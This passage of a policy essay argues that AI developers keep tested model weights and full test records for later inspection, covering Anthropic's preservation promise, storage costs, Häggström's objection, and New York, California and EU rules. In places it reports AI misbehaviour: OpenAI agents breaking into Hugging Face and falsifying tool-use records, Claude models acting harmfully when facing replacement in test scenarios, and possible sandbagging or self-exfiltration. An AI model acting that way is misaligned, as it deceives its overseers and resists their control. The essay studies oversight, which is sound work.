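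| Full transcripts and scores of every attempt, including discarded ones | They show how the developer arrived at the published figure |
| An index that links each published result to the items above | An inspector must know which versions belong together |

Much of this agrees with the advice the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives outside testers about their records. The list goes further by including the items themselves, because a tester can correctly record the version number of a grader that nobody can run any more.

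A developer won't need every item for every test. For multiple-choice questions without tools, it can leave out the test machines and outside services, and a simple program can grade the answers. A developer that can't preserve every agent test could start with the ones it used to justify a release.

### Keeping transcripts instead of weights

Developers may prefer to keep full transcripts and delete the weights, because a thief who steals a transcript can read what the model did but can't run the model. Investigators in other fields also rely heavily on records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites aviation and healthcare, where investigators use detailed data from formal reporting systems to find the causes of accidents and near misses.

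An inspector with full transcripts can recount the score and regrade the answers with a better grader. For Heron, this would expose the harmful answers that the keyword program had counted as refusals. Transcripts can also show that a host cut answers short, or that an agent failed because one of its tools had crashed. Rerunning even a perfect copy of the weights might not reveal such a fault, because the fault might not recur.

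But transcripts record a model's answers only to the questions testers asked at the time. If testers in 2028 find a new way to get dangerous answers from Heron, a record of its refusals in 2026 will not show whether the technique would have worked then. The heparin investigators needed the drug itself for the same reason. An inspector would also need the weights to make another 39 attempts if the original ten were too few to distinguish two checkpoints.

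A transcript alone doesn't prove which model produced it. A developer could run a different model or edit the text afterwards, just as someone at Par falsified a record. An inspector who has the transcript, the weights, the settings and the seed can check the text token by token. This check doesn't require the old tools or websites, because the transcript contains what they returned. But it can't show that those results were genuine, because the model would have responded the same way to invented ones. The transcript therefore needs to come from someone other than the developer, or the developer needs to have deposited it at the time of the test.

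In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

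They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted it from research access, even for its own researchers.

METR could reconstruct the sequence of events from the transcripts, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and more than 7% contained records of tool use that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

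The choice of transcripts also mattered. At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader one, and METR says it substantially expanded and revised its report as a result. An inspector should therefore be able to choose from all the transcripts, for the same reason that the FDA doesn't let a drug company choose its own reserve samples.

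Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deceptive.

Under the terms of the investigation, METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts of their actions in July could provide only indirect evidence. To test it directly, someone would have to put the same model in new situations, which may still be possible if OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy and allows an outside investigator to run it.

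## Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights

An outside investigator can run an old model only if somebody still has its weights. Developers regularly retire models to free computing power for new ones, and could delete the old weights at the same time. Anthropic has promised not to, though mostly for reasons unrelated to inspection.

### The promise of November 2025

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced on November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public and every model it deploys "for significant internal use moving forward". The commitment lasts for at least as long as the company exists.

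The announcement lists four problems with retiring models. The first is safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Retirement also takes models away from users who prefer them, and it stops researchers from comparing old models with new ones. Lastly, and most speculatively, Anthropic said that models might have morally relevant preferences about being retired. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the policy, doubts that storing weights would do much for a model's welfare by itself. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to retirement altogether.

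Anthropic described the promise as a small, low-cost first step that would let it make old models available again. It also promised that when it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and store the transcript with the weights. It made no similar promise about the records of the model's safety tests, which an inspector would need much more than the transcript.

### Which retired models people can still use

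Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still use it through the company's website, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Software developers can request access through the API, which lets their programs send questions to the model. Anthropic said it would grant these requests liberally, so an outside tester could probably run a new safety test on Opus 3 today.

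Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4 before and after its release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list for customers, gives that model's retirement date as June 15, 2026, about thirteen months after release. Requests to a retired model normally fail, so if Apollo now wanted to repeat its tests with a better method, it would probably need Anthropic to start the model again.

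Amazon and Google also run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available for a while after Anthropic withdraws it. This could help a tester in a hurry, but it does not replace a reserve sample.

A reworded version of Anthropic's promise later appeared in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic said it would keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. It also said it would try to find a way to preserve them if the company ceased to exist. The original announcement contained neither statement.

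The exception makes the promise more realistic, but also less certain because Anthropic doesn't define an extreme case. If the company closes, it only intends to try to preserve the weights. The FDA dealt with the equivalent problem by requiring a laboratory that closes to transfer its drug samples to an independent third party.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have made a comparable promise. The closest statement from OpenAI is a May 2025 social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" to give to historians in the future, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. The post covers only that model, and Altman did not specify in it how long OpenAI would keep the weights or which checkpoint it would keep. Any version of GPT-4 might satisfy a historian, but an inspector would need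 the one that produced a particular test result.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months' notice for a specialised variant, but it may act faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Outside testers can use the notice period to run more tests, but it does not commit a company to keeping the weights afterwards. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a software developer asked OpenAI to disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights of retired models, but did not ask for access to the models.

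The released version of o3, which ARC Prize compared with the preview, was due to leave OpenAI's API on December 11, 2026. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) also reports that Google would start sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models on December 1. Returning an error message would be safer, because a tester who repeated an old test under the old name might not notice that a different model had answered.

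*Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum by a user in the Netherlands, had asked the company to release the weights of these Gemini models under a licence for research and preservation when it retired the models. Anyone could then store and test a copy, as they can with Llama. But Google could not recall the weights if somebody later found a dangerous ability in them, and publication would remove any safeguards that depend on Google's control of the service.

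### How the promise compares with the FDA's rule

Anthropic did not design its policy to catch a company that had tested one model and sold another, so it would be unfair to call the policy a failed inspection rule. The comparison is still useful because readers might think Anthropic's promise already works as a reserve-sample scheme.

| | FDA rule on bioequivalence samples | Anthropic's promise |
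|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Establish which drug the volunteers took, and deter fraud | Reduce the harm from retiring models |
| Contents | The test article and the reference standard | Weights of released models and of those in significant internal use |
| Holder | The organisation that ran the study | Anthropic |
| Period | At least five years after approval, or after the study if there is no approval | At least the lifetime of the company |
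| Access | FDA inspectors | No outsider has a right of access |
| Consequence of a missing sample | The FDA may exclude that site's results | None stated |

Anthropic's promise is better on how long the weights are kept. It has no fixed end date, so as long as the company survived, it would not run out before testers developed a better method.

The larger gap is in coverage. The FDA's rule applies to the product that was studied, whether or not the company ever sells it, while Anthropic's promise applies only to models that it released or used heavily. For Opus 4, that clearly includes the final model but probably not the early snapshot that Apollo warned about, because Anthropic neither released that snapshot nor said that it had used it heavily. The promise may also exclude a helpful-only version built just for testing and the snapshots that scored highest in biology or cyberattacks, although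 Anthropic relied on those scores when it decided to release the model.

"Significant internal use" could cover some of these versions, but Anthropic has not defined the phrase. If a hundred employees spend a week testing a snapshot, that might count as significant use or as an evaluation. The word "deployed" suggests that Anthropic meant models its staff use for their work. A duty to keep every checkpoint that a published result or release decision relied on would avoid this ambiguity.

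The promise also mentions only weights. *Model weight preservation* takes this as shorthand for the weights, the model's architecture and the code that runs it. That reading is reasonable, since Anthropic wants to be able to offer the models again and could not do so with the weights alone. But Anthropic could bring back Opus 4 for customers without the system prompts, scaffolds, classifiers and test tasks behind the model's 2025 safety results, and an inspector could not repeat the tests without them.

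The commitment names only Anthropic as a holder of the weights. Nobody outside the company can confirm that a stored file exists, or that it is the file the testers used. There is no evidence that Anthropic has broken its promise. A drug company could have made the same promise about its samples in 1988, but the FDA would have learned little from a sample that the company had chosen and stored itself.

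### What it costs to store a model and to run one

Anthropic gave no figures for the cost, but anyone can estimate it. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, or individual weights. If each takes up two bytes, the file is 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes. The cost of storing it for a given period is:

cost = terabytes per copy × copies × price per terabyte per month × months

The price depends largely on how quickly the owner needs the file back. The table uses $1 per terabyte per month for a slow archive, where retrieval may take hours or days, and $25 for storage that can be read immediately. These are illustrative round figures, not supplier quotes, and they exclude retrieval fees.

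| Stored for ten years | Terabytes | Slow archive | Fast storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one copy | 2.1 | $252 | $6,300 |
| One checkpoint, three copies | 6.3 | $756 | $18,900 |
| 20 checkpoints, three copies each | 126 | $15,120 | $378,000 |

A developer needs more than one copy because disks fail and buildings burn down. Keeping three copies of each of 20 checkpoints in the slow archive costs about $1,500 a year, which is trivial for a company that can train a model of this size. *Model weight preservation* reports that three chatbots each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. These estimates are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the slow archive's cost of $25 a year per copy in this example.

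Keeping a model ready to answer questions costs far more than archiving it, because the weights must sit in the memory of expensive processors. If each processor has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill 11 of them. The model also needs working memory, and servers often hold eight processors each, so the developer uses two servers with 16 processors in total. At an assumed $3 per processor per hour, this costs $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. The ten-year total is $4.2 million, more than 16,000 times the cost of one archived copy.

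Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Keeping all 20 checkpoints running in this example would cost about $8.4 million a year. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to requiring developers to keep every tested model online, but a poor objection to requiring them to store the weights.

An inspector rarely needs a model online all the time, and renting the same 16 processors for a week would cost about $8,000. The main difficulty would be getting the model to work. Engineers might have to adapt old serving software to new processors or repair its security flaws, and their time could easily cost more than the processors. Such changes can also alter the model's answers.

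An AI developer could check its stored checkpoints once a year, as drug manufacturers do with their stored batches, by loading each one and repeating a short test with known answers. If each check took a day, the processors for all 20 checkpoints would cost about $23,000 a year. The developer would then discover a damaged file or missing program while the engineers who could fix it were probably still at the company.

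None of these figures includes the cost of security, which would probably be much higher than the cost of the disks. Poorly secured blood pressure tablets put few people in danger, but stolen model weights could do serious harm.

### When keeping the weights could be reckless

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a developer may one day have an urgent reason to destroy a model. He accepts that Anthropic's four reasons together make a considerable case for its policy, but rejects the argument about models that resist replacement. He argues that if people must choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have developed and deployed it.

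Häggström's objection concerns a model that people discover is extremely dangerous after it has been on sale for some time. It might be able to help build biological weapons, break into computer systems or improve itself. He doesn't trust tests before release to rule this out, because a capable model might deliberately perform badly on them. He also points out that since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people have repeatedly found new abilities in models months after their release.

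The developer would then need to shut the model down quickly. Häggström imagines data centres with gasoline in the sprinklers. But if the developer kept the weights, someone could still steal them, or the model itself or another AI system could copy them to an outside computer. He argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model might be unacceptably reckless, and that Anthropic should then break its promise. He thinks such a situation is plausible, and that Anthropic therefore should not have made the promise.

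METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* supports part of this argument. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and can stop its own staff from misusing it by ending internal use. Neither step removes the danger of theft, which lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights without strong security. METR concludes that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable threat.

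A reserve-sample rule would further increase the harm a theft could do, because it would require the developer to keep versions that Anthropic's commitment probably doesn't cover, including the helpful-only models that a thief would most want. Without the rule, the developer could delete these versions as soon as testing ended.

Keeping a model too long could also do much more harm than deleting it too soon. Inspectors lose evidence when a developer deletes a model early, but a theft of the weights can't be undone, because the thief can make any number of copies. If the model could help someone kill a very large number of people, even a small chance of theft could outweigh the value of the evidence.

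While a model is on sale, its developer already keeps the weights on many servers that answer requests over the internet, so one more copy on an offline disk adds little risk of theft. The objection that a reserve copy could be stolen matters most after the developer has taken the model out of service, when that copy may be the only one left.

### Offline storage, expiry dates and hashes

A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested moving a dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, where researchers could study it for a limited time before permanently deleting it. This would prevent anyone from stealing the weights over the internet and the model from copying itself out that way, but a dishonest employee could still take the weights out on a disk.

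The developer could reduce that problem by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people, so that none of them could open the file alone. Encryption would also let the developer destroy the model quickly, because destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless. This works only if no unencrypted copy survives, so the developer would also have to delete the weights from every server that had run the model.

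The weights are most exposed when somebody uses them. A re-test requires people to decrypt the file, load it onto processors, bring in the test and take out the results. An inspector could do all of this inside the secure site if processors were installed there. A test that needs a live website would not be possible, which is another reason to prefer recorded or simulated websites. Offline storage therefore suits a model that inspectors test once every few years much better than one that researchers want to use every week.

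OpenAI took a similar approach when it encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face break-in. This shows that a developer can withdraw a model in an emergency without immediately destroying the evidence, though it does not prove that the copy is safe.

A more basic weakness of a ten-year limit is that it doesn't shorten the period when a stolen model is probably most useful to a criminal. That period is the first year or two, while the model can do things that freely available models can't. By the time the limit arrives, anyone may be able to download something more capable, so the developer would be deleting the model when theft mattered least. The Olympic re-tests show the other drawback of choosing a date in advance. Most of the Beijing cases came in the last year of storage, so a limit one year shorter would have missed them.

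Regular reviews would work better than a single date. Every year, the developer and an outside expert could ask whether the stored model would give a thief anything not already public. If so, they could tighten its security or, in an extreme case, delete it. Otherwise, they could keep it more cheaply.

The most cautious option is to delete the weights and keep only their hash and the test records. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so a thief would gain nothing from stealing it. If another copy turned up, for example on a criminal's computer, investigators could use the hash to confirm which model it was. But if the developer had destroyed every copy, there would be nothing to compare the hash with, and inspectors could regrade the old answers but not ask the model new questions.

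Inspectors would probably have new questions in exactly the case that worries Häggström, where a model passes its safety tests and later proves extremely dangerous. They would want to know whether the tests were too weak, the developer had tested a different version, or the model had deliberately done badly. The answer could affect how they treated other models still on sale. Records might settle the matter, but inspectors would have a much better chance of finding out if they could run the model under tight security for a few weeks before anyone deleted it.

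*Model weight preservation* treats Häggström's concern as fairly compelling. It discusses the reply that an unbreakable promise might make misaligned AI systems more willing to cooperate with people. But it says that probably no one would believe such a promise, and that one with exceptions for safety would be more credible. Anthropic's later wording allows for exceptions, which would presumably cover the kind of model Häggström describes.

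If a rule on reserve samples made an exception for dangerous models, a developer that feared an embarrassing re-test could claim that its model was too dangerous to keep and delete the weights, which would make the claim hard to disprove. The rule could require the developer to get an outside body's agreement first. Before agreeing, that body would confirm the hash of the weights, secure the test records and, if it was safe to wait, run any tests it still needed. In an emergency that left no time for this, the developer could delete the weights immediately but would have to justify the decision afterwards from records it had deposited before the emergency began.

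## What New York, the European Union and other lawmakers require developers to keep

No law in force appears to require AI developers to keep the weights of a tested model for inspectors to examine. Lawmakers have asked for written records instead. The most detailed requirement to keep test records was in a New York law that the governor signed in December 2025, but lawmakers removed that requirement a few months later.

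### New York's first rule on test records

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, its term for the largest and most expensive models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon killing or seriously injuring 100 people.

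A separate clause required the company to record "information on the specific tests and test results" behind its safety assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The company had to keep this information "for as long as the frontier model is deployed plus five years".

New York chose a good starting date for its five years, which would have begun only when the company stopped deploying the model. The Act counted most of a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the five years would not have started while staff were still working with it. The FDA's five years for drug samples, by contrast, begin at approval and can run out while the drug is still on sale.

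With these records, an outsider could have set up the test of Heron again with the same 200 requests, scaffold and grader, but would still have needed Heron to run it. The clause was about repeating the procedure, and the Act didn't require the company to keep the model it had tested. The Act defined model weights but otherwise mentioned them only in its list of safety incidents, such as theft, that a company had to report.

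The clause applied only to assessments that the Act or the company's own protocol required, so a company might have avoided recording an extra test by leaving it out of the protocol. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the protocol, but nobody had an express right to see the recorded test results. The attorney general could presumably have obtained them in a lawsuit, and could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation.

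### How New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, a weaker California law. In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, replaced the original article with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

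The new article no longer requires developers to keep test records. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The article doesn't specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication would be the natural choice.

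This duty is much narrower because it covers only what the developer redacts. If Heron's developer publishes a long account of its biology tests and blacks out one paragraph, it must keep that paragraph, but if it publishes a two-sentence summary with no redactions, it doesn't have to keep anything. This gives developers a small reason to publish less.

The attorney general can now seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for listed failures, such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident. Failing to keep redacted information is not on the list.

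Neither the governor nor the bill's sponsors appear to have explained publicly why the test-record clause was removed. None of the ten legislative findings that open the amendment mentions it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes Hochul's general argument that building on California's law would create "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC made a similar point in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), which welcomed the prospect of fewer conflicting state rules.

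The sponsors lost some larger fights in public. City & State reports that the deal left out a ban on releasing unsafe models and a plan to use companies' computing costs, instead of their revenue, to decide which ones the law covered. It doesn't list the test records among the losses. Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, doesn't either, and it describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact". That may be fair to the Act as a whole, but it is not true for an outsider who wants to repeat a developer's tests.

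The clause most likely disappeared because the negotiators started from California's text, which had no similar clause. There is no evidence that anyone objected to it specifically, so a future bill might be able to restore it without reopening the whole argument.

### What an inspector can still use in New York and California

New York's new article contains one indirect way to protect a tested model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. If Heron's developer promised in its framework to keep every checkpoint whose safety results it published, deleting one would break the law. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

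Anthropic's promise to preserve weights would be easier to enforce if the company included it in its framework. But developers do not have to make such a promise, and the risk of a penalty for breaking it gives them a reason not to make one.

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to carry out the article. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a serious incident, and it might use this power to bring back the requirement on test records. A rule on keeping weights would be harder to defend, since storing them is neither reporting nor publishing.

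New York also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a violation, the attorney general would need to know what the tests showed and probably which model the developer tested. The law doesn't require the developer to keep that evidence. Under ordinary US court rules, a company that expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant material, which could include weights. But the company may have routinely deleted an old model before anyone threatens to sue.

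California's law has much the same gap. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same five-year rule for redacted information. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, so a developer could comply with both and still have few results worth checking.

California protects whistleblowers, but New York's law does not. The protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. This could matter a great deal, since Par's switch of drug samples was discovered only because another company official saw it. An employee could reveal that a developer had tested one checkpoint and released another. Investigators would still want both checkpoints, in case the company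 denied it.

The federal government may override state AI laws. Axios reported that President Trump signed an executive order with that aim a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Lawmakers elsewhere have also drafted rules, including Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026.

### The EU's ten-year rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only a few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

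Under Measure 10.1 of that chapter, a company must keep detailed descriptions of:

- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into larger AI systems, as far as the company knows
- the safety evaluations it ran, including their results
- the safeguards it put in place.

It must keep them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market and give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

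For Heron, these records would cover the test of 200 requests, the score of 95% and the output classifier. They may not be detailed enough for somebody to repeat the test, because "a detailed description" is a looser standard than New York's original one. The Code separately expects evaluations to be reproducible. A company can show this by, for example, securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and computing environment, or by using a publicly available API. The examples don't include a copy of the model, and nobody can use a public API to repeat the test once the company has switched the model off.

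The Code deals with the problem of versions better than most company documents do. Under its glossary, one model may have many versions, with different training, tools or safeguards. When a company assesses risk, "the model" generally means every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A helpful-only model would therefore normally count, and its test results would belong in the ten-year records. An early snapshot that the company soon replaced is less certain to count.

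The Code sets a separate period for documents about serious incidents, which a company must keep for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. These documents include an analysis of the cause, with the inputs the model received and the outputs that led to the harm.

Samwald and colleagues explain that companies must begin collecting this information before an incident, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one. The same argument applies to checkpoints. If a company deletes an old version of a model in March and discovers in June that it caused an accident, the company will have to rely on transcripts to analyze the cause.

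### Can the European Commission demand a retired model?

The EU can also test a model itself, a power that neither US state has given its inspectors. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied with the AI Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that fails to provide it.

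The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and for every kind of access the company's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed, so a company cannot comply by running the model on one slow machine. It can also make the company switch off its logs, to keep the company from learning the inspectors' questions.

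The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the organisation that ran the original test, even though that organisation would know best how to repeat it.

None of this mentions retired models, but the wording doesn't exclude them. Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and doesn't limit the Commission's power to models on sale. One purpose of an evaluation is to check whether a company complied with the law, and the conduct being checked may be in the past. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation, or five years after a continuing violation ends. Each step in an investigation, including a request for access to a model, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years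 plus any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission therefore has a good argument for access to a retired checkpoint if it still exists.

The argument is weaker for a checkpoint that the developer never released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers a snapshot like the one Apollo tested. The AI Office could answer that the snapshot was an early version of a model the developer did release. The Commission's enforcement power is two months old, so courts have had little chance to settle the point.

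A more basic problem is that the developer may have deleted the model. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a company to keep a model after retiring it. Suppose Heron goes on sale in January 2027, and its developer gives the AI Office misleading test results that month. The developer retires Heron in January 2029 and deletes the weights a few weeks later. If a former employee comes forward in 2031, the Commission will still have time to impose a fine, and the developer will still have to produce its written description of the tests, but nobody will be able to run Heron.

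The Commission could prevent this by asking for access earlier, because a developer that deleted the weights after such a request would risk a fine. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These might include preserving a model, though the regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market. The Commission would have to take either step before the developer deleted the model, and in the 2031 case it had no reason to suspect anything until two years after the deletion.

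### The retention periods compared

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Counted from | Who may see it | Are weights included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, December 2025 text (repealed) | Details and results of safety tests | Five years, plus the whole time the model is in use | End of deployment | Not stated | No |
| New York, December 2025 text (repealed) | The safety and security protocol | Five years, plus the whole time the model is in use | End of deployment | Attorney general and homeland security division | No |
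| New York, new text (from January 2027) | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least ten years | Release | AI Office | No |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Documents about serious incidents | At least five years | The incident or the document, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
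| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Nothing further | Not applicable | Not applicable | The Commission can demand access to the model | Access can include weights, if they still exist |

New York's original rule would have required developers to keep test records for longer than the EU's ten years only if a model was deployed for more than five years. Most models don't last that long. Claude Opus 4 was on sale for about thirteen months, so its developer would have had to keep its test records for a little over six years after release under New York's rule, compared with ten under the Code. However, the EU's period could end while an unusually long-lived model still had customers.

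### Orders to delete a model

A law that required developers to keep models would sometimes conflict with an order to destroy one. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after users closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

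The following year the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without proper parental permission. The company had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

These orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had, since deleting only the photos would leave it with a product built partly from them. They also protect the people in the data, because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

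A sealed reserve copy would be consistent with the first purpose if the company could not use it. It fits the second less well, because the weights might still contain the personal information. A retention rule should therefore give way to a deletion order by default. As with a model too dangerous to keep, the developer could first remove any unlawful data from the test records, then deposit the records and the hash with an independent party. An inspector could have a short, fixed time to finish any tests before the model is deleted.

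An ongoing safety investigation may justify keeping the model longer. The court or agency that orders the deletion could let an independent holder keep one encrypted copy until the investigation ends, then require its destruction. Some FTC orders have made exceptions for data that a government agency requests or that the law requires a company to keep. EU data protection law similarly limits people's right to have their data erased where another law requires a company to keep it. With an explicit retention duty, a developer would know which obligation came first.

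Keeping several checkpoints could even make deletion orders easier to obey. If a developer added the unlawful data late in training, a checkpoint saved before then would contain none of it. A developer that had recorded which data went into each checkpoint could delete the affected ones and start again from the last unaffected one. Without that record, it might have to delete everything.

### Should the law require records or the model itself?

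The best argument for requiring only records is that they are safer to hold than model weights. New York and California both require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and requiring them to keep more weights would give them more to protect.

A records rule is also easier for regulators' current staff to enforce. A lawyer in the New York attorney general's office can read a test report and ask the developer about a missing page. It may be some time before an office inside a financial regulator has the processors and engineers to run an old model, and a law requiring developers to keep many models that nobody examined would be hard to justify.

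A duty to keep every tested model would fall most heavily on the developers that test the most, because neither state requires specific tests. A careful company that tested 20 checkpoints would have to keep 20 times as many as a careless one that tested only one. The duty would also need a workable definition of "model", and even the Code's glossary leaves the word to be interpreted "as the context requires".

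These objections have reasonable answers. Apart from security, storing 20 checkpoints costs a large developer very little. A law could also require developers to keep only the versions behind results they published or relied on for a release. A regulator that can't run models itself can appoint experts who can, as the Commission may under Article 92.

The argument for requiring developers to keep the model itself is that complete, accurate records can describe a different model from the one sold. Suppose Heron's developer gives its testers a specially cautious checkpoint and sells another. The testers accurately record every request and answer, and a score of 95%. New York's original clause would have required the developer to keep these records for years, and an outsider who followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong with it. An inspector would have to compare the tested checkpoint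 with the one on sale to discover the switch.

Records also can't show how a deleted model would have done on a newer test, and the Code requires a company to update its safety report when better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on an earlier assessment.

For most AI products, records are probably enough. A company whose model suggests recipes should not have to store old checkpoints securely for a decade. The case for keeping the model is much stronger for the few developers these laws cover, because their models could contribute to deaths on a large scale and the developers rely partly on safety results to justify releasing them.

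The EU would need the smallest change to require developers to keep the exact models they tested. It already has an inspector with a right of access to weights, rules for appointing experts and a fine for refusing access. It could add the checkpoint used in each reported evaluation to the list in Measure 10.1, but that would bind only the companies that follow the Code. Binding all developers would require a change to the AI Act. New York would first have to restore the requirement to keep test records and then give somebody the right to see them.

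## A 2026 proposal: publish a hash, record the test run, deposit the model

Even if lawmakers required developers to keep tested models, an inspector would still have to confirm that a stored model was the one that produced the published result. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and founding digital minister, proposed a way to do this in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), a short post from August 28. Safety cases are arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Tang had worked on AI testing before, and Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) lists Tang among those who attended the opening of Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center.

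Tang complains that outsiders can't confirm that a developer tested the same system they are using, or that the transcript of the test is complete. Makers of operating systems keep their code secret, but a list of hashes, one for each component, still identifies the exact version. AI models have no such list, so the "Model 4.5" that customers use today may differ from the one they use tomorrow.

Tang proposes three steps:

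1. The developer publishes a hash of each version it releases, as part of the model's name.
2. It runs the tests for its safety report inside a trusted execution environment, which records the full transcripts and the hashes of the inputs.
3. It puts an identical copy of the released model in escrow, to be opened on a schedule agreed in advance.

### What a hash commits the developer to

A developer can publish a hash of its model's weights without revealing anything about them. It can't later present different weights as the ones it hashed, because nobody can find a second file with the same hash in practice.

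Hashing alone may not keep a short file secret. An outsider who suspected that a system prompt was a particular sentence could hash that sentence and see whether the result matched. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it and keep the number with the file.

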